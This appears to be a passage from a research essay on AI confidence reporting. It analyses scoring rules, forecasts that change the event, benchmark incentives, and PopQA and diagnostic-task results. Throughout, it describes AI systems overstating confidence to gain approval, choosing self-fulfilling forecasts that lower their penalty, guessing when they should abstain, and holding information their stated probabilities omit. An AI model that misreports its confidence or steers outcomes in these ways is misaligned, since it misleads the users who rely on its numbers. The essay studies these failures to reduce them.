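Even if a system is scored in every case, it may still have a stake in the decision, for instance because its training also rewards finished tasks. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) designs scoring rules that compensate for an expert's stake in the decision. In *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) assume that the user can't change the score and can only choose when to approve.

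Under the Brier score, a system that believes p and states r gives up (r − p)² in accuracy. If approval is worth v to it on the same scale, it will overstate by up to √v to get approval. The user should therefore put her bar at

t + √v.

With v = 0.01, the programmer's bar is 0.9. A system that believes 0.85 will state 0.9 and get its command run, as it should, while one that believes 0.75 would give up 0.0225 to gain 0.01 and so stays honest. She runs exactly the commands that are worth running, although the numbers are no longer calibrated. (Everything between 0.8 and 0.9 now appears as 0.9, which would mislead a user with a threshold of 0.875.)

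The bar can't be higher than 1, so for her the method works only if v is at most 0.04. At λ = 99 the limit is 0.0001. The logarithmic score has no such limit, because an AI that falsely claims certainty risks an infinite penalty, but the bar can become very high. If approval is worth one nat of accuracy, the programmer must set it at about 99.94%. She also has to know v. A developer might be able to work it out from the training rewards, but a user probably can't.

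### Forecasts that change the event

When the AI forecasts an event, the forecast may alter the outcome. Suppose a supplier sees the probability the system gives for goods arriving by Friday, and tries a little harder when it is high. If the system states q, the true probability is 0.49 + 0.3q. An honest system would then say 70%, because saying so makes the true probability 0.49 + 0.21 = 0.70.

A system that minimises its expected Brier penalty would report 85%. This report raises the true chance to 74.5% and lowers the expected penalty from 0.210 to 0.201. The penalty falls because events closer to certainty are easier to forecast, and this benefit outweighs the added penalty for an inaccurate report. A user with a threshold of 0.8 would then rely on the delivery and lose 0.275 on average.

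Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that this is the usual case. For any strictly proper rule, there are situations in which the only self-consistent forecast isn't the best one to give. If the forecast's influence is drawn at random from a broad class, the best forecast is almost never self-consistent unless it is 0% or 100%. They also show that, for a yes-or-no event under the Brier score, the error is at most the strength of the influence times the distance of the stated number from 50%. In the delivery example, that limit is 0.3 × 0.35, or 10.5 percentage points, which equals the system's actual error.

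In one example, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers withdraw money if the forecast alarms them. Under the formula used for their reaction, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent, meaning that publishing the forecast makes the chance of a run equal to it. But under the Brier penalty, the AI does best by forecasting a run with certainty, which makes the chance of one 94.6%, although a forecast of 10% would have kept it at 10%.

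In simulations with five possible outcomes, where the forecast had a random linear influence on the outcome, the average straight-line distance between the stated and true probabilities was 0.10. These are toy models and don't show how strongly real forecasts influence events.

For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues construct scoring rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close to honesty as one likes. These rules penalize errors much more heavily at some points of the scale than at others. To keep the error in the delivery example under about 0.7 points, their rule penalizes a small error near 67% about 34 times as heavily as the same error near 50%. If the influence were as strong as the forecast itself, the factor would be about 130,000. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can do this, and an error roughly proportional to the influence always remains possible.

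Changing the training works better than changing the score. If each update adjusts the forecast while treating the outcomes as fixed, the system never learns to steer the event. Starting from 50%, the delivery forecast would move to 64%, 68.2%, 69.5% and so on towards 70%. In the bank example, the same procedure also ends at a self-consistent forecast, but it reaches 10% when it starts from 50% and 90% when it starts from 65%.

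### What current training rewards

In the calibration-reward experiments described earlier, the developers knew the right answers and could score every response, so a model couldn't avoid being scored by reporting low confidence. The failures above become a danger when developers train on outcomes from real use, where nobody learns how the declined answers would have turned out.

Models trained and selected in the ordinary way have a simpler problem. Kalai and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models guess because most benchmarks reward guessing, by scoring both a wrong answer and "I don't know" as zero. In the standard example, a system that answers everything scores 70%, and one that withholds its low-confidence answers scores 54%. The benchmark favours the guesser, but a programmer who runs every answer she is given has an expected value of −0.50 with the guesser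 and 0.30 with the other system.

Accuracy grading explains why a model answers when it should abstain, but it doesn't by itself explain a false confidence number, because it doesn't reward the number. Other parts of training may reward it. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that training on human ratings can amplify overconfident language, which looks like the problem of a system that gains from approval.

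The reward that Damani and colleagues used does attach a price to the number, and it turns out to be a sale of shares. With y equal to 1 or 0, their reward for stating q simplifies to

y − (y − q)² = 2qy − q².

If the model states a confidence of q, it scores 2q − q² when its answer is right and −q² when it is wrong. Because every answer gets a score, the model does best on average by reporting its confidence honestly at all levels, not just above one user's threshold. The trained model's small calibration gap on HotpotQA, achieved with little loss of accuracy, is the best evidence that developers can train a model to state useful confidence numbers. It doesn't establish that the model already had an honest belief before training and was misreporting it.

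### Announcing the payoffs in the prompt

Most users can't retrain a model, but they can tell it what they stand to gain and lose. Under the I-CALM prompt, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0.4. The prompt also includes a request for a confidence number and five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. Compared with abstaining, a right answer gains 0.6 and a wrong one loses 1.4, so λ is 7/3 and the threshold for answering is 0.7.

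Zong and colleagues tested it on PopQA, a set of factual questions, many of them obscure. The table converts their results to the programmer's scale, on which a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −7/3, and declining every question scores 0.

| Model | No special instructions | Told to say "I don't know" if unsure | Cutoff on stated confidence | I-CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | −0.75 | 0.08 | −0.04 | −0.10 |
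| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −0.48 | −0.06 | −0.07 | −0.05 |
| Llama 3 8B | −1.23 | 0.00 | −0.40 | −0.32 |

I-CALM removes most of the loss from guessing, but with all three models a user would have done better by declining every question. Only the plain instruction to admit ignorance beat declining everything, and on Llama it did so by suppressing 99.8% of the answers. The cutoff might have done better at a stricter level, because Zong and colleagues set it to let through as many answers as I-CALM did.

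Another way to score the methods is to subtract the share of right answers withheld from the share of wrong answers withheld. On this measure, I-CALM beat the best comparable method by 28.7% on average, but the results varied by model: I-CALM was 78% better on Llama, 16% better on Gemini, and 8% worse on GPT-5 mini.

The size of the announced stakes hardly mattered. In a version for GPT-5 mini without the principles, 41.8% of the answers it gave were wrong. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100 should have made it answer only when more than 99% sure, but 42.5% of its answers were still wrong. A reward of 40 for abstaining cut the figure to 28.5%. Even then, the model gave about two thirds of the answers it had right, although no answer could earn more than 1. This agrees with the RiskEval finding that models ignore penalties. The models seem to treat the mention of a reward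 for abstaining as a hint about what the user wants, rather than use its value to calculate whether to answer.

Asking for confidence also changed how often the model answered. When Zong and colleagues removed the request for confidence from the prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 25% of the questions instead of 56%, and the share of its answers that were wrong fell from 36% to 26%. A user who asks for an answer and a confidence number in the same message may therefore get answers that the model would otherwise have withheld. This would violate the assumption in Good's theorem that asking does not change the available options.

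### Whether stated probabilities fit the model's choices

If a model has a belief and reports it honestly, its choices should fit the report. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, without assuming anything about the model's preferences. They gave GPT-5 (with minimal and high reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout descriptions of patients in four diagnostic tasks, covering heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. In one chat, the model stated the probability that the patient had the condition. In a separate chat, it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred.

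An honest stated probability should reflect all the model's information about the diagnosis. Among patients given a 30% probability of illness, for example, the model's decision shouldn't help predict who is ill. But the decision did help in all 16 combinations of model and task, though the effect was small for the stronger models. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting illness by about 5% on average for DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5 with high reasoning, 6% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 15% for Llama. Recalibrating the probabilities didn't remove the effect.

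This suggests that the programmer could ask the system, in a separate chat, whether it would run the command itself. If its choices identify the safe quarter of the low-rated commands, as recognising simple queries did in an earlier section, her payoff would rise from 0.30 to 0.325.

Yamin and colleagues also checked whether choices shift steadily towards diagnosis as the stated probability rises. The choices clearly did so in 9 of the 16 combinations and clearly didn't in one, Llama on fever. The other six results were consistent with choices that sometimes stayed the same as the probability rose but never shifted away from diagnosis.

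Studies that seem to disagree about whether models act on their stated confidence mostly measured different things. Models' choices tend to follow their stated confidence while the stakes stay fixed, as Barkan and colleagues and Kumaran found, but barely respond when the stakes change, as Wang and colleagues, Moon, and Zong and colleagues found. The result from Yamin and colleagues concerns what a model's stated confidence omits. A model can choose in line with it most of the time and still have information that shows up only in its choices.

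This could happen even if the model hides nothing. If each reply is a noisy reading of one internal estimate, a decision made in a separate chat is a second reading, and two readings predict better than one. A perfect result would not have proved honesty either, because a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could pass the tests, as Yamin and colleagues note.

Some of their evidence suggests that the models may have no settled belief to conceal. A coherent forecaster's probability of illness should equal the average of the probabilities it would give after learning another fact about the patient, weighted by how likely it thinks each possibility is. The models were usually much further from this average than a simple statistical model was, and none was consistently the closest. Llama's probabilities also changed considerably when the prompt said they would be judged by squared error, which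 shouldn't change an honest forecaster's answers. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, the change was no larger than the variation from asking the same question again. But the earlier finding that a model evaluates its answer before anyone asks suggests that there is at least something to report.

If a system has a stable estimate but misstates it because it is rewarded for doing so, the developer should change the incentives, by checking declined answers or giving the system a share of the payoff. If its numbers vary with the wording of the question and from one occasion to the next, better incentives at the moment of asking can't give it a stable belief. Averaging several replies will then remove some of the noise, and training against known outcomes may make the system's estimates steadier.

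To look for signs of whether a system is seeking approval or reporting out of habit, a user can tell it different cutoffs for similar commands. Lovén and Tarkoma's model predicts that the reports of a system seeking approval will cluster exactly at the cutoff, so the cluster should move when the cutoff changes. Many current systems' reports cluster at 90% or 95% anyway. If the cluster stays there whatever the cutoff, it is more likely a habit, and the user can correct for it using her record of past outcomes.
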